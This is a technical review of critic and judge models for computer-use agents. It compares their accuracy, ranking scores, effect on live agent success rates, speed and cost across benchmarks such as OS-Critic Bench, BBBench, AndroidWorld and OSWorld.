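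Wu and colleagues tested GUI-Critic-R1, the critic by Wanyan and colleagues, on OS-Critic Bench. It judged 439 of the 738 actions correctly (59.5 per cent), nine more than its untrained backbone, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On Wanyan and colleagues' own test of new phone instructions, it had beaten the same backbone by 94 items out of 656.

GUI-Critic-R1 was trained only on phone screens, but it judged only 3 more phone items correctly than its backbone, compared with 9 more on the web and 3 fewer on desktops. Wu and colleagues attribute its weak results to the narrow range and small size of its training data. The input format may also have hurt it, because its developers mark each click with a red circle, whereas Wu and colleagues' standard instructions give coordinates as text.

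The critic's behaviour changed in a way that accuracy does not show. The table shows how often several judges rejected actions on OS-Critic Bench and how many of those rejections were correct, assuming that half of the actions are valid.

| Judge | Objections | Justified | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 343 | 212 | 62% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 195 | 128 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 252 | 171 | 68% |
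| GUI-Critic-R1 | 150 | 110 | 73% |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 239 | 186 | 78% |
| HiViG's critic | about 68 | about 61 | 90% |

GUI-Critic-R1 objects less often than its backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and is right somewhat more often when it does, but it misses more wrong actions. This pattern is much stronger in the critic from HiViG, the system in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, which wrongly rejects only 1.9 per cent of valid actions but lets through more than four-fifths of the wrong ones. Training almost eliminated its wrong objections but did not raise its accuracy, which is 59.3 per cent, slightly below the 61.0 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B, the model family it was built from.

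The HiViG team describes OS-Critic Bench as entirely new to its critic, but this is doubtful for the web part, where the critic did best. Some of those items come from ScaleCUA's web data, and the team trained the critic on recordings from ScaleCUA. Wu and colleagues kept the test items out of their own training data, but the HiViG team may not have done the same.

In a third test, Fan and colleagues had GUI-Critic-R1 rank actions that agents had proposed for the same step. Averaged over six sets of recorded steps, it scored a right action above a wrong one in 56, 57 and 63 per cent of cases for three agents, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The general model Jev reached 71 and 70 per cent for the first two agents. The critic's skill therefore carries over only weakly to other tests.

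### Ranking every action on a page

Yes-or-no critics do much worse on BBBench, whose candidate actions cover nearly everything an agent could do on a screen. The table shows each judge's overall ranking score (NDCG) from *Beyond Binary*, followed by how often the judge put an action above one from the next level down. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | NDCG | Optimal above suboptimal | Suboptimal above distractor | Distractor above unrelated |
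|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.5 | 77.4 | 59.8 | 75.0 |
| BBCritic-7B | 83.2 | 78.7 | 52.7 | 74.1 |
| GPT-4o | 80.7 | 80.3 | 48.0 | 69.6 |
| BBCritic-3B | 80.6 | 81.0 | 51.2 | 66.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (backbone) | 77.8 | 74.3 | 46.9 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.6 | 80.7 | 62.5 | 71.4 |
| GAIA's critic | 63.5 | 77.2 | 45.7 | 55.3 |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 38.5 | 26.5 | 47.6 | 37.0 |

BBCritic-7B scores 5.4 points higher than its backbone and comes within 1.3 points of GPT-5. Both yes-or-no critics score far below the same backbone. *Beyond Binary* attributes this to their training, which sorts actions into two groups and never rewards ranking them within a group. Such training doesn't teach a critic to score the cart icon above "Back" when it rejects both.

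That can explain a poor ordering of the rejected actions, but not GUI-Critic-R1's score. On a typical BBBench page, with 3 optimal actions, 1 suboptimal, 5 distractors and 22 unrelated errors, a random order would average an NDCG of about 49. GUI-Critic-R1 does worse than random, scoring 38.5 and putting optimal actions above suboptimal ones only 27 per cent of the time. Since the same critic beats guessing on other tests, the more likely explanation is that the scoring method misreads its output.

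*Beyond Binary* scores the two kinds of judge differently. General models, including the backbone, write down a number from 0 to 10. For yes-or-no critics, the score is the logit of the word "Correct", which is the raw value a language model assigns to a possible next word before converting all such values into probabilities. A logit means little by itself. If *a* is the logit of "Correct" and *b* that of "Wrong", and the critic chooses between these two words, then

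P("Correct") = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

An action with a low *a* can still be approved if its *b* is lower, while an action with a higher *a* can be rejected. Ranking actions by *a* alone misses this because it ignores *b*.

This is apparently what happened on the page where the task was to subscribe to OpenAI's YouTube channel. *Beyond Binary* lists 11 of the candidate actions with the verdicts and scores of GAIA's critic. The critic approved the two clicks on "Subscribe" and rejected the other nine actions. Its only mistakes were rejecting two roundabout but valid actions. Yet the "Subscribe" clicks have logits of −4.66 and −4.62, lower than the −3.81 for a rejected action, opening an app without naming one. Ranked by logit, the two approved clicks come seventh and eighth out of 11. The critic's verdicts order the actions better than its scores do, although *Beyond Binary* presents the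 page as evidence that yes-or-no training destroys the ordering of actions.

GUI-Critic-R1 has a further handicap because it writes its reasons before its verdict. The reasons usually determine the verdict, and Mao and colleagues found that its probabilities were almost always close to 0 or 1, which makes them little help in ranking 31 actions. A fairer test would rank all the judges by the probability of approval, or have the critics and their backbone use the same scale. Without such a test, BBBench shows only that these critics are poorly suited to ranking by this method, not that training made them worse judges.

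The general models' scores also need to be read with caution. Gemini 3 Flash's NDCG barely rises, from 55.1 when only the first eight places count to only 55.5 for the full ranking, while GPT-4o's rises from 74.9 to 80.7. A complete ranking should gain from the later places, so Gemini probably failed to return usable scores for many pages.

### Detours and plausible mistakes

Almost every judge is close to chance at scoring a wasteful but valid action above a plausible error. Gemini 3 Pro does best with 62.5 per cent, GPT-5 gets 59.8, and BBCritic's two versions barely exceed 50. The scoring method can't fully explain these results, because the general models and BBCritic used different methods and both did badly.

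These cases are hard because whether an action is correct depends on what happens after the next screen. In the "Subscribe" task, the screenshot doesn't show that the channel's menu leads to a subscription and the search bar doesn't. Annotators could replay disputed actions, but the judge had to predict where they would lead. Missing knowledge of the interface is a plausible cause of error here, more so than on tests where most wrong actions contradict the user's request.

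The labels are a bigger problem for trained critics, because training on recordings usually counts a valid detour as an error too. More data of the same kind helps little. *Beyond Binary* reports that training BBCritic-3B on four times as many phone examples raised its accuracy on these pairs from 48.2 to 51.2 per cent.

BBCritic does better when it only has to pick the best of a few proposals on an unfamiliar platform. On recorded web tasks from Mind2Web, the agent Qwen2.5-VL-7B alone chose the right action in 57.5 per cent of steps. Adding BBCritic-7B, trained only on phone data, raised this to 61.9 per cent, and including web examples in the critic's training data raised it further, to 64.8 per cent. On ScreenSpot-V2, where a model must click a described control, the same phone-trained critic raised accuracy from 66.8 to 81.0 per cent by choosing among eight clicks. *Beyond Binary* doesn't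 compare this with the untrained backbone choosing among the same eight clicks, so some of the gain may come from having more attempts.

### What critics do for live agents

Wanyan and colleagues tested GUI-Critic-R1 on AndroidWorld's 116 phone tasks, with Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the agent. Adding the critic raised the agent's success rate from 22.4 to 27.6 per cent, or from 26 tasks to 32. When the critic was instead GUI-Critic-R1's base model, without the critic training, the rate was about 20 per cent. GUI-Critic-R1 also saved steps in 32 per cent of the tasks whose outcome it didn't change, compared with 26 per cent for GPT-4o and 22 per cent for the base model.

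A gain of six tasks could be chance, but other groups found gains of similar size. *Beyond Binary* ran a Qwen2.5-VL agent on the same tasks:

| Critic | How it was used | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 25.5% |
| GAIA's critic | Choosing among proposals | 26.8% |
| GAIA's critic | Rejecting and asking again | 27.2% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | Rejecting and asking again | 29.4% |
| BBCritic-3B | Choosing among proposals | 29.8% |
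| BBCritic-7B | Choosing among proposals | 30.2% |

GUI-Critic-R1 scores about one task lower than BBCritic-7B, although its BBBench score is less than half as high. Most of its disadvantage disappears when it can give verdicts the way it was trained to. All the critics are within four tasks of each other, so the experiment can't show which is best.

Wu and colleagues compared three judges using two agents. The table shows the share of tasks completed on AndroidWorld and on OSWorld, which has roughly 369 desktop tasks.

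| Agent | Test | No judge | GPT-4o | GUI-Critic-R1 | OS-Oracle-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | OSWorld | 29.2% | 28.5% | 24.2% | 31.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | AndroidWorld | 31.6% | 30.2% | 31.0% | 33.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | OSWorld | 5.0% | 4.7% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | AndroidWorld | 22.4% | 24.0% | 29.4% | 31.9% |

The 2025 claim that GPT-4o lowers an agent's performance rests on the first two rows. The agent there lost about three tasks on OSWorld and two on AndroidWorld, well within chance, and the other agent lost one task and gained two. These results show no measurable effect from GPT-4o. Although GUI-Critic-R1 was trained to judge and GPT-4o was not, it did more harm in one case, where UI-TARS completed about 18 fewer desktop tasks.

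OS-Oracle-7B is the only judge that helped in all four rows. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, its gain of about 24 tasks on OSWorld is too large to be chance, and its gain of 11 on AndroidWorld is borderline. Its gains with UI-TARS, about seven tasks and two tasks, are weak evidence by themselves.

Wu and colleagues publish two examples in which GPT-4o judged wrongly and their critic judged correctly. In the first, the agent proposes using a shortcut to select the file name in an image editor's export dialog before replacing it. GPT-4o objects that the text is already highlighted, which Wu and colleagues call a hallucination. In the second, the user wants a calendar event at 17:00, but the clock on the screen is set to 18:00 and the agent proposes pressing "OK". GPT-4o approves, noting only that "a specific time has been selected". GPT-4o evidently identified the functions of the shortcut and the "OK"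 button correctly, but it misread the screen in the first case and did not check the time in the second. Neither example therefore supports the explanation that it lacked knowledge of the interface.

### Agents that can't use the advice

OS-Oracle-7B gave the same kind of verdicts to both agents but helped UI-TARS much less. Wu and colleagues attribute this to UI-TARS's limited ability to follow instructions. Its developers trained it to turn a screenshot and a task into an action, and it may not be able to use a critique. A correct verdict doesn't help if UI-TARS responds by proposing the same click again.

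The explanation is plausible, though Wu and colleagues don't report how often UI-TARS changed its action after an objection. Qwen2.5-VL-72B also had more room for improvement, since it completed only 5 per cent of the desktop tasks on its own. Its mistakes may have been easier to catch.

A simple calculation shows how the agent and the judge depend on each other. Suppose the agent gets one second chance after an objection and then carries out whatever it proposes. Let *p* be the share of its first proposals that are valid, *c* the share of wrong actions the judge catches, and *f* the share of valid actions it rejects. After a justified objection, the second proposal is valid with probability *q*. After a wrong objection, it is still valid with probability *u*. The judge then changes the share of valid actions by

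gain = (1 − *p*) × *c* × *q* − *p* × *f* × (1 − *u*)

An agent that ignores all advice has *q* = 0 and *u* = 1, so the gain is zero with any judge. The next table uses *c* and *f* from OS-Critic Bench and assumes that the agent finds a valid action after half of the justified objections and keeps to a valid action after 80 per cent of the wrong objections. The last two columns give the gain in percentage points.

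| Judge | Wrong actions caught | Valid actions rejected | Agent right 70% of the time | Agent right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 22% | +3.9 | −3.0 |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 30% | 11% | +3.0 | −1.3 |
| OS-Oracle-7B | 50% | 14% | +5.6 | −1.5 |
| HiViG's critic | 17% | 2% | +2.3 | +0.1 |

The values of *q* and *u* are guesses, and a strong agent's mistakes are probably harder to catch than those on OS-Critic Bench. Still, the pattern doesn't depend much on the exact numbers. A judge that frequently objects helps a weak agent but harms a strong one, because a strong agent makes fewer errors, so more of the judge's objections are to valid actions. HiViG's critic catches the fewest errors but is the only one of the four that doesn't harm the stronger agent.

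Agents have improved a good deal since the critics of 2025 appeared. Agents trained with *PACT* (2026), a method for keeping their actions consistent with their plans, score 69 per cent on AndroidWorld and 44 per cent on OSWorld. The agents Wu and colleagues tested scored at most 32 and 29 per cent without a critic. A critic that helped those agents might well hinder newer ones.

A critic can also help an agent that can't interpret criticism, by filtering its training data. Wu and colleagues collected 10,000 phone actions from two agents and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them. Its success rate on AndroidWorld rose from 10.3 to 12.1 per cent. Training only on the actions that OS-Oracle-7B approved, with two passes over the data instead of one, raised it to 15.5 per cent. The model trained on the filtered data completed only four more tasks than the one trained on all the data, so the difference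 could be chance.

### Three platforms and a stronger agent

HiViG has the widest comparison of critics, testing several judges on 154 web, 138 phone and 145 Windows tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed with Gemini 3 Flash as the agent, and the last column shows the average with the weaker agent Qwen3-VL-32B.

| Judge | Web | Phone | Desktop | Average | Average with Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
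| None | 30.5% | 58.0% | 35.8% | 41.4% | 31.0% |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 26.6% | 55.1% | 37.9% | 39.9% | 29.2% |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL-32B | 29.9% | 55.8% | 37.9% | 41.2% | 32.5% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 22.1% | 53.6% | 32.5% | 36.1% | 32.4% |
| HiViG (8B) | 45.5% | 61.6% | 44.2% | 50.4% | 38.3% |

The untrained judges made little difference to Gemini, but GUI-Critic-R1 lowered its average by 5.3 points. With the critic, Gemini completed 13 fewer web tasks, six fewer phone tasks and about five fewer desktop tasks. Twelve of the 13 web losses were on GitLab and a content management site, whose dense pages look very different from the phone apps in the critic's training data. But the critic also hurt Gemini's results on phone tasks. On the same phone tasks, it raised the weaker Qwen agent's success rate from 44.2 to 49.3 per cent, which is consistent with the calculation above.

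The HiViG team repeated the experiment three times with the Qwen agent. GUI-Critic-R1 raised the agent's average success rate on phones from 44.4 to 49.0 per cent, with little variation between runs. On the web and desktops, the agent did slightly worse with the critic than without it. Together with the AndroidWorld results, this is fairly good evidence that GUI-Critic-R1 helps moderately capable general agents on phones. There is no comparable evidence for other platforms or for stronger agents.

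HiViG raised Gemini's average by 9.0 points, or about 40 tasks out of 437, too many to be chance. Eight of the 12 additional desktop tasks Gemini completed were in office software, where it completed 10 of 43 tasks, up from 2. HiViG's training data covered all three platforms, so unlike GUI-Critic-R1, it didn't have to transfer to a new one.

HiViG's lead over the untrained 8B judge, 50.4 per cent to 39.9 per cent, overstates what training a critic contributes, because HiViG also gives the agent a summary of its progress. On the web, HiViG's verdicts without the summary added 7 tasks to Gemini's total, compared with 23 for the full system. Gemini still completed 13 more tasks with those verdicts alone than with the untrained 8B judge.

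The two 8B judges differed in their instructions as well as their training. The HiViG team gave the untrained judge instructions from earlier work, which told it to check whether an action contributes to the task, is feasible and is efficient. A judge told to check efficiency may reject valid detours more often, and wrong objections are the errors that harm a strong agent most.

### Seconds per step

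Specialised critics have a clearer advantage in speed. The HiViG team timed whole steps, including the agent's own work, on 20 web tasks with Qwen3-VL-32B as the agent. The team ran the agent and the judge on its own hardware, with two H100 GPUs for each.

| Judge | Seconds per step | Added by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2 | |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| HiViG, verdicts only | 15.2 | 7.0 |
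| HiViG, verdicts and summary | 17.4 | 9.2 |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.5 | 13.3 |
| Untrained Qwen3-VL-32B | 37.9 | 29.7 |

The untrained 8B judge adds nearly twice as much time as HiViG does, although both models are the same size. It may write longer reasons, and each objection also requires another call to the agent. The untrained 32B judge adds more than twice as much time as the untrained 8B one.

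BBCritic is faster still because it writes no text. *Beyond Binary* reports 1.6 seconds per step for its 3-billion-parameter version and 2.2 seconds for the larger one, against 5.9 seconds for Qwen2.5-VL-7B when it reasons in writing. GPT-5 took 10.8 seconds per item and Gemini 3 Pro took 32.1. Over a 30-step task with one judgement per step, that comes to about 47 seconds with the smaller BBCritic, more than five minutes with GPT-5 and 16 minutes with Gemini 3 Pro. However, BBCritic can't tell the agent what is wrong, and the agent has to spend time producing several proposals for it to choose from.

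Neither work gives prices, so any cost comparison has to rely on hardware. HiViG's critic took about four hours to train on eight H100 processors, not counting the computing used by the larger model to generate its 52,000 training examples. A developer who runs the critic then pays for its processors even when they are idle, but pays for a commercial general model by the call. A small critic is therefore likely to be cheaper for developers who check many actions a day. Those who check only a few, such as payments and deletions, would probably pay less for a general model.

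## How well general models judge when they are better equipped

General models may have judged badly in 2025 because of the questions and inputs researchers gave them, rather than because they lacked knowledge. If so, the same model should judge much better with a clearer question, better inputs or a way to look things up. Andrade and colleagues' two-step method is some evidence for this, since it improved verdicts on whole attempts without adding outside facts. A better score from a newer model is weaker evidence, because that model may also have learned more about interfaces in training.

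### One question and one probability

In Vanguard, the system by Mao and colleagues, a small model makes four proposals, and the general model Jev answers a separate yes-or-no question about each distinct action among them. The larger Qwen3-VL-8B chooses the step only if no proposal scores above the threshold. Jev's vendor, TypeSafe AI, says the model computes each probability in a single pass and writes no text.

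In one web task, for example, the next step was to select a processor. Two of the four proposals correctly chose an Intel Core i3, and the other two chose a different processor. Jev gave the right choice a probability of 0.97 and the wrong one 0.02. On its own, Qwen3-VL-8B would have skipped ahead to the memory field.

Mao and colleagues replaced Jev with other judges, keeping the proposals the same and leaving about the same share of steps to Qwen3-VL-8B. One was GUI-Critic-R1, which received its own published instructions and a screenshot with the click marked. The figures are the share of steps the whole system got right, not the judges' own accuracy.

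| Judge | Web steps (1,795) | Phone steps (525) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 66.2% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, asked the same question as Jev | 65.8% | 45.9% |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | 57.0% | 42.5% |
| Random verdicts | about 50% | about 37% |
| No judge, Qwen3-VL-8B chooses every step | 63.8% | 48.8% |

The row for random verdicts is an estimate from the success rates of the two models that choose actions. Compared with that estimate, GUI-Critic-R1 added about 7 points on the web and 5 or 6 on phones, less than half of what Jev added. AUROC, which measures judging more directly, was 0.807 for Jev and 0.583 for GUI-Critic-R1 on the web, and 0.714 for Jev and 0.654 for GUI-Critic-R1 on phones. GUI-Critic-R1 came closer to Jev on phones, the platform it was trained for.

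Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model of about the critic's size, also did better than the critic. It led by about 158 steps on the web and 18 on phones, though the phone lead could be due to chance. But Qwen3-VL-8B is a generation newer than the critic's backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Mao and colleagues didn't test that backbone on these proposals, so the comparison can't show whether critic training helped or harmed.

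In another of their comparisons, a better model improved results on phones much more than a better question did. When Qwen3-VL-8B graded each action from 0 to 9, the system got 62.8 per cent of web steps and 44.2 per cent of phone steps right. With Jev's yes-or-no question, the same model did somewhat better on the web, at 65.3 per cent, but no better on phones, at 44.0 per cent. The larger Qwen3-VL-32B, given the same yes-or-no question, reached 66.6 per cent on the web and 49.0 per cent on phones, while Jev reached 66.6 and 51.0 per cent.

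The benefit of the 32-billion-parameter model on phones, about 26 steps, is probably real. It contrasts with the Qwen2.5-VL results on GUI-Critic-Test, where a tenfold increase in size made almost no difference. The phone judge has no written list of controls, so the larger model may be better at recognising what is under the marked point.

### What kind of model Jev is

Mao and colleagues call Jev a "general decision model". They used it unmodified, and used labelled steps only to choose the question's wording and the threshold. They don't describe how TypeSafe AI trained it, so its training may have included judgements of interface actions.

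Jev's results elsewhere suggest that it can judge more than interface actions. On ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, Jev had an F1 of 66.6 per cent. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a model trained specifically to judge mathematical steps, had 63.0, and the general model Qwen3-32B had 61.0. Still, TypeSafe AI built Jev to answer questions with probabilities, so it may be a specialised judge that works across subjects.

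Jev also weakens the argument that small critics are faster and cheaper. In the tests on recorded steps, judging all the proposals for one step took about half a second, including the time to send the request to TypeSafe AI. In a live test on AndroidWorld's 116 phone tasks, Jev's judgements cost $0.47 in total, or about 0.03 cents per step. The system completed 29.3 per cent of the tasks, about the same as Qwen3-VL-8B alone (28.0 per cent), although the larger model chose only 29 per cent of the steps. However, Jev gives the agent a probability without explaining what is wrong with a proposal.

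Jev can also improve the larger model's choices. Qwen3-VL-8B got 64.4 per cent of 820 web steps right when it proposed a single action. When it proposed four and Jev picked one, the figure rose to 71.1 per cent. This corrected 71 steps and made 16 wrong that had been right. Using Jev this way avoids much of the harm that wrong objections cause, because Jev only chooses among actions the larger model has already proposed.

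### Breaking a long attempt into small questions

SeekJudge, by Wan and colleagues, changes the judging procedure by using a written timeline to judge each whole attempt. It also gives a verdict on each step. One or more models can fill its four roles. Two roles write the timeline, one reads it and generates questions, and one answers them from single screenshots.

If the task was to rename an audio file, a question from the model reading the timeline might be whether "my_audio" appears in the list on the last screen. After at most eight rounds of questions, the model sorts every step into one of nine classes, three of which count as wrong. It also scores the whole attempt on seven scales, such as progress towards completion and the reliability of the evidence for failure. A small statistical model turns those seven scores into a verdict.

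Wan and colleagues trained a small model, SeekJudge-9B, to perform all four roles. They tested it on CUAStepBench, their set of 278 difficult attempts, against other models in the same framework and against two earlier frameworks, CUAJudge and OS-Themis. CUAJudge gives a model many screenshots at once. OS-Themis divides the judgement among several critics, whose input grows with the length of the attempt. Neither was designed to label individual steps, so Wan and colleagues added SeekJudge's instructions for doing so. The table shows how well each judge found the roughly 500 wrong steps.

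| Framework | Model | Objections justified | Wrong steps found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeekJudge | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash | 48.7% | 43.0% | 45.7% |
| SeekJudge | SeekJudge-9B | 44.5% | 33.1% | 38.0% |
| CUAJudge | GPT-5-mini | 49.5% | 30.6% | 37.9% |
| SeekJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.4% | 20.4% | 27.3% |
| CUAJudge | Qwen3-VL-8B | 66.7% | 12.6% | 21.2% |
| OS-Themis | Qwen3-VL-8B | 17.0% | 14.2% | 15.5% |

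The last three rows use the same model, so they show the effect of the framework. Qwen3-VL-8B found 20 per cent of the wrong steps when run in SeekJudge and 13 or 14 per cent when run in the other frameworks. In OS-Themis, its F1 was no better than that of a judge that calls every step wrong, although OS-Themis may suffer from instructions it wasn't designed for. The model made more difference than the framework. Within SeekJudge, replacing Qwen3-VL-8B with the two large general models raised the F1 by 18 points.

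Those two general models, which were not trained to judge interface actions, also beat SeekJudge-9B, the trained 9-billion-parameter model. They should have an advantage, because SeekJudge-9B learned by imitating similar models. Wan and colleagues recorded DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3.0 Flash performing the four roles on 10,905 tasks, then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the recordings. If general models lacked the knowledge needed to judge steps, their recordings would be poor training data. SeekJudge-9B is more like a small copy of a well-equipped general judge. The table has no score for Qwen3.5-9B before fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much the imitation helped.

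### A high F1 and a lenient judge

On whole attempts, the specialised SeekJudge-9B and the GPT-5-mini judge were about equally accurate, although SeekJudge-9B had a higher F1 (74.2 per cent against 68.5). The human expert's precision, recall and accuracy imply that 145 of the 278 attempts succeeded. The other counts below follow from each judge's precision and recall, and some are approximate.

| Judge | Successes recognised (of 145) | Failures recognised (of 133) | Accuracy | F1 |
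|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 122 | 103 | 81% | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 102 | 118 | 79% | 77.9% |
| Large general models in SeekJudge | 131 | 59 | 68% | 74.9% |
| SeekJudge-9B | 117 | 79 | 71% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5-mini in CUAJudge | 88 | 109 | 71% | 68.5% |
| Approving everything | 145 | 0 | 52% | 68.6% |

F1 does not count correctly recognised failures, so it favours lenient judges here. GPT-5-mini has the same F1 as a judge that approves every attempt, although it recognised 82 per cent of the failures. The large general models in SeekJudge, which did best on single steps, approved more than half of the failed attempts. The choice of threshold explains part of this, since Wan and colleagues used the same one for every model and test.

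SeekJudge-9B has a more convincing lead on AgentRewardBench, a set of human-labelled web attempts that Wan and colleagues did not select themselves. It recognised 79 per cent of the successful attempts, compared with 54 per cent for the GPT-5-mini judge, and about three-quarters of each judge's approvals were correct. A small trained model can therefore be better than a small commercial one at judging whole attempts.

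GPT-5.5 came within five verdicts of the human expert when it worked through Codex, which can open files and run commands. The result may slightly overstate how well it judges, because the same Codex setup had helped to check the labels.

Wan and colleagues calculated that, on 43 attempts, Codex cost at least about a hundred times as much as the cheaper judges, and that SeekJudge-9B was the cheapest at every length. They priced SeekJudge-9B at $0.04 per million input tokens (pieces of text or image) and $0.20 per million output tokens, and counted repeated input as free. A developer who runs it on rarely used hardware would save less.

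### Letting the judge look for evidence

*AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges benefit from choosing what to look at. People wrote pairs of similar instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Swapping the recordings within a pair matches each instruction with a competent attempt at the other task. In one case, the instruction calls for a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows someone drawing a pentagon, then recolouring and exporting it as requested.

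Each model judged the attempts in two ways. As a direct judge, it received all the screenshots at once, reduced to 512 by 332 pixels. Some models received four screenshots combined into one image. As an agentic judge, it worked in a coding tool and chose which files to open. The table shows *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of successes recognised and the share of failures recognised, on 528 difficult items. Random guessing would score 50 per cent.

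| Model | Everything at once | With tools | Average screenshots opened with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6% | 80.9% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4% | 77.7% | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66.5% | 69.2% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6% | 70.4% | 6.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1% | 46.8% | 1.0 |

With tools, GPT-5.5 recognised 72 per cent of the successes, up from 56, and 90 per cent of the failures, up from 81. Because both figures rose, the tools must have made it better at telling successes from failures, rather than just stricter or more lenient. This is the strongest support in these studies for the rival explanation, because the model's knowledge was the same with and without tools.

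Letting a judge choose its evidence with tools can fail if the judge doesn't recognise when it hasn't seen enough. Gemma 4 31B, for example, opened an average of one screenshot per attempt, although half of the attempts had 121 steps or more.

The table may exaggerate how much tools harm Qwen 3.6 27B's performance. Lù and colleagues selected the difficult items by running three other models as agentic judges, including one from the Qwen family, and keeping the items that these models often got wrong. This could make agentic judges built on similar models look worse. On the easier items, Qwen 3.6 27B still did better without tools, but by only 2.4 points.

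Scores also depend on the coding tool. With the same instructions, Qwen 3.6 27B scored 71.6 per cent in Codex, 70.4 in OpenCode and 51.2 in OpenHands. A test that used only OpenHands would have suggested that the model could barely judge at all. The tools differ in how they select screenshots and manage long inputs, but Lù and colleagues didn't test these features separately, so GPT-5.5's gain could come from sharper images, fewer images or more time to work.

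### Judging every step with GPT-5.6

*OSWorld-Pro* tests how well newer general models judge single steps within long desktop tasks. It splits each of its 305 tasks into smaller goals, such as adding a chart to a spreadsheet. For each step, people recorded which goal the agent was pursuing, whether that goal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the goal. Three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 answered the same questions. They received the agent's whole attempt, including its written reasoning, in one request.

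The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no". The models used their highest reasoning setting. The human row shows how well a second person's answers matched the labels.

| Judge | Goal pursued | Feasible | Progress | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 98.4% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.0% | 61.9% | 74.7% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 97.6% | 62.0% | 69.2% | 94.8% |
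| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.7% | 58.9% | 52.8% | 93.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly as good as people at recognising which goal a step served and when the goal was complete. It was much worse at judging whether a step made progress, the question closest to whether an action is right. Some of these cases are hard to judge, for example when a step adds a function to a program but also introduces a bug. But a second person agreed with the labels far more often than the model did, so ambiguity explains only part of the gap.

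The more expensive versions, which are presumably larger, judged progress better. Sol also judged progress better at the highest reasoning setting (74.7 per cent) than with no reasoning (69.5 per cent), although intermediate settings gave mixed results.

Missing knowledge is a more plausible cause of error in judging feasibility than in the other judgements. A goal may be impossible because a menu lacks the required option or the system lacks a necessary file. Always answering "feasible" would score about 46 per cent, so Sol's 61.9 per cent is modest. Extra reasoning made Sol more optimistic, as it marked 9.7 per cent of cases as infeasible without reasoning and 5.1 per cent at its highest setting, while people marked 15.3 per cent. Sol may lack knowledge of what these applications can do, or it may overestimate the agent's ability to find a way. Seeing the agent's reasoning could add to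 this optimism, since Jev judged worse when Mao and colleagues showed it such text.

Judging all 305 tasks this way cost about $250 with Sol (82 cents per task) and $15 with Luna (5 cents per task). Only the GPT-5.6 models accepted requests with so many screenshots, so *OSWorld-Pro* has no comparable scores for Claude or Gemini as judges.

### Why whole attempts don't settle the question

Of these four systems, only Vanguard judges an action before the agent carries it out. The others judge it afterwards, so they can use its observed effect instead of having to predict it.

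Judging a whole attempt also requires finding a few decisive details among a hundred or more screens. Tools such as Codex help with that search, but they would help less in judging one proposed click, because most of the relevant evidence is already on the current screen. GPT-5.5's 12-point gain therefore can't be assumed to carry over to judging actions before they are executed.

The kinds of mistake also differ. AgentHorizon's failures are recordings of people competently carrying out a different instruction, so they contain few of the misplaced clicks and useless repetitions that a judge of an agent's next action has to catch. CUAStepBench counts a detour as correct if the agent recovers from it, but a pre-execution judge should often reject it.

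The direct evidence on single actions therefore comes mostly from the Vanguard experiments and from a separate study in which Fan and colleagues ran Jev on GUI-Critic-Test. It shows that a general model can judge better than a specialised critic from 2025. It gives less support to the idea that the general models of that year would have judged well if they had been better equipped, because changing the question had only a small effect. Changing the input had a larger effect in tests by Mao and colleagues, but those tests mainly showed how much worse a model judges when it can't see the screen.

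### What "general" still means

By 2026, the leading general models had some training in interfaces. Google and Anthropic both offer computer use as a feature of their general models and publish developer guides for it. The Qwen team subtitled its announcement of Qwen3.5, which Mao and colleagues cite, "Towards Native Multimodal Agents".

*OSWorld-Pro* infers from the newer models' behaviour that their developers deliberately trained them to use interfaces. With Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent, 41 per cent of drags and pointer movements made progress towards the goal, compared with 74 per cent with Opus 4.8. The figure for clicks rose from 86 to 93 per cent. Qwen 3.8 27B completed 32 per cent of the tasks, compared with 10 per cent for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model of the same size. Better vision or planning could explain part of the improvement.

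This complicates the test of the 2025 claim. If a general model from 2026 judges clicks better than GPT-4o did, its developer may have supplied the knowledge of controls and conventions that GPT-4o lacked. The improvement would then support the missing-knowledge explanation, but it would count against the idea that this knowledge has to come from a small critic trained on labelled actions.

Specialised critics have also become harder to distinguish from general models. SeekJudge-9B learned to judge from general models, and Jev specialises in judging but works across subjects. "General" and "specialised" now cover several separate choices, including model size, whether the model has been trained to operate interfaces and whether it has been trained to judge. A comparison between GPT-5.5 and a critic from 2025 varies all of these at once.

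To isolate one of these choices, researchers would need to give the same judging task to two versions of a model that differ only in interface training. UI-TARS-1.5-7B and its backbone come closest to such a pair, but UI-TARS operates interfaces poorly by 2026 standards.
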